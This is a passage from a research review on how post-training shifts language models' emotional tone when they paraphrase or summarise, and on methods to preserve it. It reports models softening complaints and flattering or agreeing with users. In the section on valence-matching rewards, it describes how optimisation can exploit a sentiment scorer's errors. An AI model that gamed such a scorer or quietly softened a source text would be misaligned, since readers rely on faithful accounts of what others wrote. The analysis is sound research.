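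The evidence against a small effect is much weaker:

- The comparison covers only two pairs of models, both from 2023 or 2024, and developers have changed their training methods since.
- Only five of the 20 starting texts were chosen to cover the range of valence.
- VADER supplied the scores, so a complaint could become milder with little change in its score.
- Perez and colleagues do not describe how they prompted the base models, which often fail to follow an instruction to rephrase. A base model that continued the text instead would be doing a different task from the instruct model.

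The six tuned models also differed from one another, so tuning does not lead every model to the same tone. For example, GPT-4o-mini's convergence point for valence was 0.20 to 0.70 higher than Llama 3 8B's.

### Training stages in story writing

Comparing a base model with its instruct version measures the combined effect of SFT and every later training stage. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated these stages using OLMo 32B, an open model with versions available before SFT (the base model), after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. All four versions share the same pretraining.

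Each version continued human short stories that the researchers had cut off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90%. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a set of guided writing workshops, and StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. A classifier labeled every sentence with one emotion, so the researchers could compare the continuations with what the human authors had written.

In the human continuations, 41% of sentences for *New Yorker* stories and 23% for StoryStar stories expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. Post-training (all training after the base model) reduced these emotions and increased neutral sentences, while other emotions stayed comparatively stable. This looks more like emotional blunting than a shift toward optimism, because conflict is usually unpleasant but surprise and curiosity often aren't.

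The stories had already narrowed before preference training. Human stories linger on one subject and then jump to another, and Li and colleagues measured how uneven these movements were. For *New Yorker* stories, unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model and 15% below it after SFT. This measures subject matter, not tone, but they found that narrowing continued through the stages on their other measures too. The base model received only the story, while the later versions received an instruction, so the change of prompt could explain some of the difference between base and SFT, but not between SFT and DPO.

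### Emotional tone before and after post-training

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a shift away from optimism between a base model and the finished model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then used the model's internal activity on these stories to calculate a typical pattern for each emotion. They measured how strongly each pattern appeared in the two models just before a reply.

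After post-training, patterns for "brooding", "gloomy", "sad" and "reflective" were stronger, and patterns for "playful" and "enthusiastic" were weaker, but so were those for "spiteful" and "obstinate". Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a move toward lower valence and lower arousal, meaning less positive and less energetic emotion. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90).

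The replies changed in the same way. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model gave a flattered reply, while the finished model replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The researchers suggest that training discouraged both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

That pattern does not fit the idea that post-training makes models cheerful in general. But the prompts mostly involved emotional situations or questions about the assistant itself. A model can respond soberly to flattery and still soften a hotel complaint when paraphrasing it.

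The effect also varies between developers. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, compared base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the open OLMo model. They measured expressions of frustration after users had repeatedly rejected the models' answers. The base models expressed broadly similar levels of frustration, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the conversation had a neutral opening, Gemma's instruct version expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, its base version in 2%, and the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo in none.

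Soligo and colleagues then changed Gemma's tone with preference training alone. They used DPO to train the instruct model on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, in which a calm reply was marked as better than a frustrated one. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on other kinds of question. Preference training on a small dataset can therefore have a strong effect on emotional tone, but the direction of the change depends on the pairs. If the pairs had favoured faithful paraphrases over softened ones, the same method might have made rewrites harsher.

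The researchers' comparison of base and instruct models also offers a way to test base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. They gave every model the same opening of a reply and scored only what came next. A researcher could do the same for paraphrase by supplying the hotel complaint and the first few words of a faithful rewrite.

Soligo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet paraphrase the openings so that Gemma's style would not influence the results, and told it to keep the same level of emotion. Even if Claude softened the openings, every model started from the same text, so the comparison between models was still fair.

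A tuned model's softening is unlikely to come from failing to detect the source's tone. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a simple classifier used a Llama model's internal activity to detect emotion in clinical vignettes that contained no emotion words. It scored 0.988 with the base model and 0.981 with the instruct version, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning changed emotion-related activity mainly while a model was writing, not reading. The change was large in one small Llama model and absent in Mistral 7B.

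### Replies and rewrites

The clearest recent evidence that tuning can make text more optimistic comes from replies to investors. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) collected posts from the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets that argued for or against buying a company's shares. They had Mistral 7B reply to each post and compared its replies with human users' replies on 15,206 posts.

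To measure optimism, they had the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B read the post, with or without a reply, and estimate the probability that the share price would soon rise. According to the base reader, replies were on average more optimistic than the human ones by 0.022 for the base model and 0.108 for the instruct model. About four fifths of the instruct model's difference from the human replies therefore appeared after base training.

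With the instruct reader, the instruct model's lead over people was much larger, at about 0.26. Most of this came from the human replies, which lowered the estimated probability by 0.23, while the model's replies raised it by only 0.03. The base reader's figures imply that the same human replies raised the probability by at least 0.06. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on the reader, but the instruct model scored as more optimistic than the base model with both readers.

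On pessimistic posts, the instruct model's replies were still more optimistic than the human ones, by 0.10 with one reader and 0.13 with the other. So the model was not simply agreeing with the posters, which should have made its replies to these posts more pessimistic than the human ones.

But if a post warns that a company will run out of cash by spring, a reply can reasonably mention that the company might find new investors, while a paraphrase that adds this changes the argument. The study did not test paraphrases of the posts, so it does not show whether the instruct model would have kept such a warning in one.

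Answers to ordinary questions give more mixed results. Ha and O'Donoghue's comparison of human and ChatGPT answers used four collections, with these average VADER scores and lengths:

| Questions | Human score | ChatGPT score | Human words | ChatGPT words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.34 | 0.08 | 82 | 196 |
| Finance | 0.46 | 0.74 | 176 | 233 |
| Open questions | 0.11 | 0.38 | 31 | 356 |
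| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.67 | 193 | 183 |

ChatGPT scored higher in three of the four, but its answers to the open questions were more than 11 times as long. If a text scoring 0.11 grew by that much and kept its tone, VADER would score it at about 0.79, so the rise to 0.38 is weak evidence of optimism. The computer science answers are better evidence, because ChatGPT's were slightly shorter and still scored 0.18 higher. The same gap was only 0.02 on a second tool, TextBlob.

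*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that a chatbot rarely gave negative replies to negative prompts and almost never gave them to neutral or positive ones, a pattern it calls a "tone floor". This may be appropriate in conversation, since an angry customer usually doesn't want an angry answer, but a paraphrase with the same tone floor could not convey the customer's anger. The telephone game suggests that the pattern does not fully extend to paraphrasing, because the angry message's main accusations were still present after 50 rephrasings.

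A source text may limit a model's own tone by giving it something to match. There is indirect evidence from a different task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, where Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose a sum of money. When a prompt contained only one outcome, eight of nine tuned models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. When two models rated many outcomes in one prompt, the bias toward gains disappeared in one and slightly reversed in the other. In both rating and rewriting, a positive default seems to matter most when the prompt provides no comparison.

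### Other possible causes

Some of a model's positive tone may come from ordinary human writing. Marks and Vollberg tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which had received no SFT or preference training. On a scale from -50 to +50, it rated a £5 win at about +41 but a £5 loss at only about -32. Marks and Vollberg point to earlier findings that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across languages, so a model trained to predict text could inherit the imbalance. They treat the result as preliminary because it comes from one base model, which its provider withdrew before they could repeat the test with improved prompts.

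Similar evidence comes from an older Google product, Smart Reply, which suggested short answers to emails. In 2016, before anyone used RLHF to train chatbots, Google's engineers reported that the model, which they had trained to predict people's replies, strongly favoured positive ones. They added a rule to make sure users also saw a negative option. People probably accept invitations by email more often than they refuse them, so the model could have learned the tendency from accurate data.

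Developers also choose the text a base model is trained on. Perez and colleagues suggest that filtering this text may already have made their base models about as positive as people prefer, which would explain why the instruct versions looked no different. Newer base models may also have been trained on chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule this out for recent models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. If preference training made earlier chatbots more positive and their output was then used to train new base models, comparing a new base model with its tuned version would understate the effect of preference training.

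Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could also be the cause, as could the chat format, which marks the user's message and cues the model to reply as the assistant. Balasubramaniam and colleagues do not separate the effects of either from those of preference training. Mistral AI built this early instruct model by fine-tuning on public conversation data, and it may have had no preference training. If so, the extra optimism about shares came from examples of helpful answers or from the chat format.

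Safety training is partly a form of preference training, as in the work of Bai and colleagues, but it is narrower, because a rater who marks an insult as harmful has not expressed a preference for good news. The telephone game results fit this distinction. Tuning seemed to strengthen the pull toward non-toxic text, while the level of positivity at which texts settled hardly changed. A model could therefore learn to remove abuse from a complaint without learning to play down the complaint itself.

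Instructions can also change tone without any training. When Balasubramaniam and colleagues told the instruct model that it was a professional investor, its lead over human replies shrank by about 14% with the instruct reader. The same sentence slightly widened the base model's lead. Soligo and colleagues added reassuring sentences to Gemma's prompts, and average frustration in short conversations fell from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale. Someone who tests a commercial writing tool usually cannot see its instructions. If they ask for a warm, professional tone, the tester could easily attribute that tone to preference training.

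For summaries, the comparison of SFT models with their PPO and DPO versions at least holds most of these causes constant. It showed a narrower emotional range but did not establish whether the summaries became more positive or more negative. The same test would be fairly easy to run for paraphrases, because OLMo is available at each stage of training.

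## Ways to keep the original tone

Developers can try to preserve tone by changing the training objective, the reward model or the example texts. People using a finished chatbot can only change the instructions, choose among several outputs, or correct for the change in tone afterwards.

### A weaker penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty for the loss of emotional range in their summarisers, tried weakening it for emotional words. Their multilingual study writes the new objective as

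E[r(x, y) - β Σ wᵢ KLᵢ], where wᵢ = 1 - γsᵢ

KLᵢ is the penalty on the i-th word of the summary. sᵢ is 1 if a sentiment tool marks that word as emotional and 0 otherwise. Developers choose γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, emotional words get half the usual penalty.

| Training | Sentiment variance | Divergence from source sentiment | ROUGE-L | Share of lost variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
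| SFT only | 0.210 | 0.082 | 35.8 | |
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 36.8 | 0% |
| New penalty, γ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 36.5 | 42% |
| New penalty, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 36.3 | 52% |
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | | 36.2 | 71% |

Krasitskii and colleagues report that their penalty reduces drift by 18.2% and 21.7%, but these figures do not follow from their table. In the table, ordinary RLHF reduced variance by 0.089, and the penalty restored 0.037 or 0.046 of that, which is 42% or 52% of the loss and more than they claim. Dividing the same gains by the SFT model's total variance gives 17.6% and 21.9%, the closest match to the reported figures. Human annotators gave the new summaries an average of 2.9 for expressiveness, compared with 2.1 for ordinary RLHF and 3.4 for SFT.

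However, the last row shows that a simpler change, halving β for every word, restored more of the lost variance (71%), with almost the same ROUGE-L score as the new penalty at γ = 0.5. These results give no reason to single out emotional words. In these experiments, a larger β also moved summaries further from the SFT model, the reverse of what theory predicts, so the benefit may not carry over to other training programs.

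Weakening the penalty could even remove more of the original tone. Suppose a calm phrase earns 0.1 points more reward than an angry one. Training then cuts the odds of the angry phrase to 61% of their original value when β is 0.2 and to 37% when β is 0.1. Weakening the penalty only on angry words could have a similar effect. The method is more promising if emotional words earn more reward and the penalty limits their use.

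The formula also ignores the tone of the source. It lowers the penalty for emotional words whether the source is angry or neutral, so a summary of a dull report could become dramatic, and the rise in variance would look like an improvement. Because the formula works word by word, it misses complaints that contain no emotional words.

### A reward for matching the source

A more direct approach is to subtract points from the reward when the valence of the rewrite differs from that of the source:

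new reward = r(x, y) - λ |V_out - V_in|

λ sets the cost of each unit of difference. The example below uses a hotel complaint with a valence of -0.8, and the same invented rewards and SFT probabilities as before. β is 0.05 and λ is 0.5.

| Rewrite | Valence | Old reward | New reward | Share of output, old reward | Share of output, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | -0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4% | 84.5% |
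| Softened | -0.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 92.4% | 15.5% |
| Cheerful | +0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.2% | Under 0.1% |

The softened version originally scored 0.2 points higher than the faithful one, and its valence differs from the source's by 0.5, so λ has to exceed 0.4 for the faithful version to score higher. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes muted praise as well as softened complaints.

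The weakness of this method is the scorer. VADER's scores for a "horrible" room and a "not great" one differ by only 0.03, so with λ at 0.5, replacing "horrible" with "not great" would lower the reward by 0.015 points. A model could also soften the remark about damp and add a harsh word about the breakfast, which would leave the total score unchanged. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits the scorer's mistakes, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

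Scoring the tone of each sentence against its counterpart in the source would make it harder for the model to offset one change in tone with another. This works for paraphrases, but sentences in a summary often have no counterpart in the source. Developers should also test the finished model with a different scorer and with human readers, since the scorer used in training would not detect changes that exploit its errors.

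According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried a similar penalty for sycophancy. They subtracted a measure of agreement with the user from the reward, and selecting the highest-scoring of several answers then produced less sycophancy.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues derive how large such a penalty needs to be. They look for the model that stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF without agreeing with a user's false belief more often than the reference model does. To get it, a developer subtracts λ* from the reward of every agreeing answer:

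λ* = max(0, β ln(m_agree / m_correct))

m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and correcting answers. If ordinary training would not increase agreement, λ* is zero and training is unchanged.

The same formula can limit softening if "softened or cheerful" replaces "agreeing". In the hotel example, 40% of the reference model's rewrites are softened or cheerful. With β at 0.2, ordinary training raises that share to 62%. The formula gives a λ* of 0.18, and subtracting this from the reward of both the softened and cheerful versions keeps the share at 40%.

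The method does not reduce the share below 40%, though, because it stops preference training from softening the tone further but leaves any softening that the SFT model already does. In the example, the complaint is at -0.8 and the SFT model's rewrites average -0.55, so a penalty that only prevents an increase would still leave a gap of about 0.25.

A version for valence would also have to handle degrees of softening, because agreement in this formula is yes or no, whereas valence is a scale. A penalty proportional to valence can keep the average at its old level, but developers would generally have to find the size of the penalty by numerical search. In the hotel example, it is about 0.24 points per unit of valence. For glowing reviews, the penalty would have to become a bonus, since penalizing positive wording would only make the praise milder.

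Calculating λ* for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, because each calculation requires many sampled answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. If applied to tone, a single penalty could preserve the average tone while making some complaints milder and others harsher.

They have not tested the correction in training, and they warn that optimisation may exploit errors in the program that detects agreement. Agreement can be implicit or appear only in which points an answer includes. Tone has the same problem, because a summary that leaves out the worst complaint may contain no sentence that a detector would recognise as softened.

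### Retraining the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward model itself. For each of five unwanted features, such as jargon and flattery, they added training pairs in which the answer with the feature was the worse one:

1. They found pairs in the preference data in which neither answer had the feature.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature.
3. They labelled the original preferred answer as better than the new version of the rejected one.
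4. They fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs, along with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

On average across the five features, reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The largest improvements were for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1 points), while length improved by 3.4 points.

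Disagreement rose for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs made them choose those answers even less often.

Positive wording was not among the five features, but a similar overcorrection seems likely. If every new pair rejected a cheerful answer, the reward model could learn to prefer gloomy ones. Pairs for rewriting would need to penalise changes of tone in both directions:

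| Text to paraphrase | Better paraphrase | Worse paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint | "Reception ignored both our requests for a repair." | "Reception was a little slow to arrange a repair." |
| A complaint | "The room smelled damp." | "The room stank of damp." |
| Praise | "We had never eaten a better hotel breakfast." | "The hotel breakfast was good." |
| A neutral statement | "Breakfast runs from seven to ten." | "You can enjoy a lovely breakfast from seven to ten." |

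The worse paraphrase should also be, as far as possible, an edited copy of the better one. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added the unwanted feature to an answer that raters had already rejected, so a reward model could rank the pair correctly because of the answer's other faults and learn little about the feature.

The study measured only the reward models' choices and did not train a language model with the corrected versions. So even for vagueness and jargon, it is unclear how much the correction would improve a chatbot's writing.

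### Fine-tuning on human text

The Warwick researchers proposed fine-tuning the language model to preserve human emotional expression better. ScienceBlog reports, without giving figures, that this showed promise and that the sentiment of the resulting text matched human writing more closely.

A model can match human writing overall without keeping the tone of any particular text. Suppose half of a set of human tweets score -0.6 for sentiment and half score +0.6. A model could reproduce that mix while turning some angry tweets into happy ones and as many happy tweets into angry ones. To learn paraphrasing, the model needs human texts paired with human paraphrases that keep their tone. Such pairs are harder to collect than tweets, because people also soften texts when they rewrite them.

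Training for a human style may also damage the content. The Decoder's *Making AI sound human comes at the cost of meaning, researchers show* describes this trade-off in research on social media posts. A classifier could still tell the models' replies from human ones with 70% to 80% accuracy, and base models often imitated people better than instruction-tuned ones. Because of the trade-off, a test of fine-tuning should check that paraphrases keep the source's facts as well as its emotional tone.

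### Instructions and word choice

The simplest repair is to ask the model to keep the tone, but in the Warwick study this was not enough.

Alessa and colleagues tested a similar instruction on summaries, along with 14 other methods. (The other three of the paper's 18 methods are for fact-checking.) Some methods changed the prompt or had the model revise a draft. Others summarised the beginning, middle and end separately, reordered the source, or altered the choice of words during generation. The table shows the share of summaries with a framing change.

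| Model and source | No repair | Range across the 15 methods | Methods that lowered the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Amazon | 14.5% | 13.6% to 21.2% | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 21.9% | 21.0% to 31.3% | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Amazon | 14.9% | 18.9% to 26.6% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 22.1% | 20.9% to 31.2% | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini, Amazon | 34.5% | 22.5% to 33.2% | 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 26.2% | 24.9% to 34.3% | 5 |

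No method lowered the rate in all six cases. The instruction to preserve sentiment and cover the whole text worked best, lowering it in four. On interviews, it lowered the rate for all three models, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. On Amazon reviews, it cut Phi-3-mini's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%.

That last increase may have little to do with the instruction. Llama-3.2-3B had rates between 23.0% and 24.0% on Amazon with five quite different prompts, and its summaries had almost the same measured similarity to each part of the review. The whole increase could have come from something these runs shared and the original run lacked, such as longer summaries. If so, it is safer to compare the methods with one another than with the original run.

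One method multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 before the model chooses its next word. A model that would have chosen a negative word 40% of the time then does so about 17% of the time. Alessa and colleagues call this method the most effective against framing changes because it gave Llama-3-8B its lowest rate of such changes on Amazon reviews, 13.6%. But on interviews, it raised that model's rate from 21.9% to 24.9%.

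The method pushes every summary in the same direction, whatever the tone of the source. It could stop a model from making praise sound neutral, which was the most common change in the Amazon summaries, but it would also make complaints milder. If it corrects more positive reviews than it distorts negative ones, the total number of framing changes can fall even though the negative reviews now sound too positive. The worse results on interviews fit this explanation, since those summaries more often turned negative sources neutral. The paper does not break down the repaired summaries by the direction of the change in tone, so the explanation can't be confirmed.

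Another method runs the model a second time at each step, with an added prompt that encourages the unwanted behaviour. It then lowers the probability of words that this prompt makes more likely, so it needs no fixed list of words. If "lovely" has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.3 with the added prompt, its weight falls to 37% of its original value. In principle, the added prompt could call for a more cheerful summary for complaints and a flatter one for praise. As Alessa and colleagues used it, the method lowered the rate only for Phi-3-mini on Amazon reviews.

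### Choosing among several rewrites

A service can also generate several rewrites and keep the one whose valence is closest to the source's. This needs no training, and it works for praise as well as complaints.

In the hotel example, the model wrote the faithful version 38% of the time after preference training with β at 0.2. If the service generates four rewrites, the chance that at least one is faithful is 1 - 0.62⁴, or 85%. With eight, it is 98%. The average valence with four rewrites is about -0.73, compared with -0.44 for a single rewrite and -0.8 for the complaint.

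Selection works much worse if training has nearly eliminated faithful rewrites. With β at 0.05, the model writes a faithful one only 3.4% of the time. A set of four rewrites then has a 13% chance of including one, and a service would need to generate about 55 rewrites to raise that chance to 85%.

The choice also depends on the scorer. Suppose a guest wrote "The room was horrible", and the model offers two paraphrases:

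| Text | VADER score | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| "The room was horrible." (original) | -0.54 | |
| "The room was terrible." | -0.48 | 0.07 |
| "The room was not great." | -0.51 | 0.03 |

VADER would select the softened paraphrase. Generating more rewrites can make this worse, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that matches the original's score by chance. A theorem by Shapira and colleagues about this kind of selection also implies that, with more candidates, any fault common among the highest-scoring ones becomes more common in the output.

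A better procedure would first discard rewrites that change or omit facts, then use two different scorers to compare the tone of the rest with that of the source. If none is close enough to the source, the service can generate more or tell the user that it found no good match.

### Quoting the source

Tone often depends on a few phrases, which a model can quote. A summary of the hotel complaint might read: "The guest reports a room that 'smelled of damp' and a front desk that 'ignored two requests for a repair', and 'will not be coming back'." The strongest words are the guest's own, so the model doesn't soften them.

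A program can check the quotations by searching for them in the source. The search does not use a sentiment score, so a scoring error cannot make it accept a milder phrase.

Krasitskii and colleagues also treat summaries made of copied sentences as preserving sentiment by design. But a model can copy only the pleasant parts. For a single review, a user could therefore prompt the model to include the reviewer's overall verdict and strongest criticism as well as any praise. For many reviews, a program could choose quotations in proportion to the number of guests who made each point.

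Copying can also make a summary less useful. In the same paper, summaries built from copied sentences scored 32.7 on ROUGE-L, compared with 38.9 for summaries in the model's own words and 36.1 for a mixture. Quoting is also unsuitable when the user wants a paraphrase to hide who wrote the text, since a distinctive phrase can identify the author.

Keeping the original beside the rewrite avoids some of these problems. In *Identifying Public Response Topics to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rephrase social media replies to the US health agency's posts about COVID-19. Rephrasing helped software group the replies by topic, but Xin, Yin and colleagues advise researchers to read the original and rephrased text together when sarcasm, distrust or anger matters.

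### Estimating the original sentiment

Researchers who have only the rewritten versions of texts can try to estimate how positive the originals were. The Warwick team's first remedy was to predict the sentiment of the original tweets from that of the rephrased ones, according to Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*. ScienceBlog reports that the predictions were successful but does not give their accuracy.

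If rewrites follow the line used earlier, V_out = 0.05 + 0.7 × V_in, reversing it gives

V_in = (V_out - 0.05) / 0.7

A rewrite that scores -0.51 would then come from a source that scores -0.8. In practice, rewrites do not fall exactly on a line, and the division enlarges any error, so a rewrite that scores 0.1 too high gives an estimate of the source's score that is 0.14 too high.

A prediction model instead handles these errors by pulling its estimates toward the average. Suppose the original scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the rewrites are scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2. Reversing the line gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.49, which makes opinion look more extreme than it was. The best linear prediction gives 0.33, which makes opinion look milder. Both methods get the average right if the texts resemble those used to fit the line, so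 they are better suited to estimating average opinion than to finding the angriest customers.

The correction also assumes that a known model rewrote every text using a known prompt. If a researcher applied the formula to a tweet written without AI, it would change a score of -0.5 to -0.79. In a collection that mixes human and rewritten tweets, the researcher would first have to tell them apart or estimate how many there are of each. A new version of the chatbot could require a different formula, so the researcher would need new pairs of originals and rewrites to fit it.

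Even a perfect estimate of the change in tone can correct only the sentiment score. That can help someone studying public opinion, but a hotel manager who reads a softened complaint still doesn't see what the guest wrote.

### When the user wants a softer tone

Sometimes users want a softer tone. A guest who has drafted an angry complaint may think a calmer version is more likely to get a refund. A manager may want to remove sarcasm from feedback before sending it. These users are changing their own words, and they can read the result before anyone else does.

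"We were disappointed that reception did not respond to either of our requests for a repair" is more polite than the original but makes the same accusation. A user who asks for politeness may not have agreed to a weaker claim, so a writing tool should treat making the text more polite and weakening its claims as separate changes.

When the text belongs to somebody else, however, keeping its tone is the safer default, even if the reader would find a gentler version more pleasant. If a hotel manager asks for a summary of a guest's complaint, the guest has not agreed to milder wording, and the manager may use the summary to decide whether to repair the shower. The manager could still ask for a gentler summary, for instance to share with staff.

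Many requests are ambiguous. "Make this more professional" could mean correcting the grammar, removing insults or toning down the criticism. A system could write a faithful version and a softer one, and ask the user to choose only when they differ in a way that matters, such as a missing threat or a milder verdict. Asking every time would annoy users, and the two versions would often be almost the same.

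Training could allow for the user's choice as well. The penalty for a change of tone can use a target valence in place of the source's:

new reward = r(x, y) - λ |V_out - V_target|

By default, the target valence would equal the source's. If the user in the hotel example asked for a calmer complaint, the target might move from -0.8 to -0.4. A separate check would still have to confirm that the model kept the facts, because it can reach -0.4 by leaving out a problem as easily as by describing it politely.

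If a system softens a text, it can disclose the change. A note such as "I changed 'ignored' to 'did not respond to' and removed 'idiots'" lets the user restore either word. The model's account of its changes may be incomplete, so a program that compares the two texts and highlights evaluative words that have changed or disappeared would be more reliable. For a summary of many reviews, a website could link each point to the reviews behind it and show how many reviewers complained.

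Readers learn nothing about tone from a general label such as "AI-generated." In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) studied how disclosing AI involvement affects readers, together with the article's sentiment and framing. About 180 people in the US took part in the main experiment, and another 45 formed a baseline group. A similar experiment could give readers a softened complaint with no label, a general AI label, or a list of the softened phrases, and then ask how serious the problem was. If only the list brought their answers close to those of people who had read the original, a general label would not be enough.
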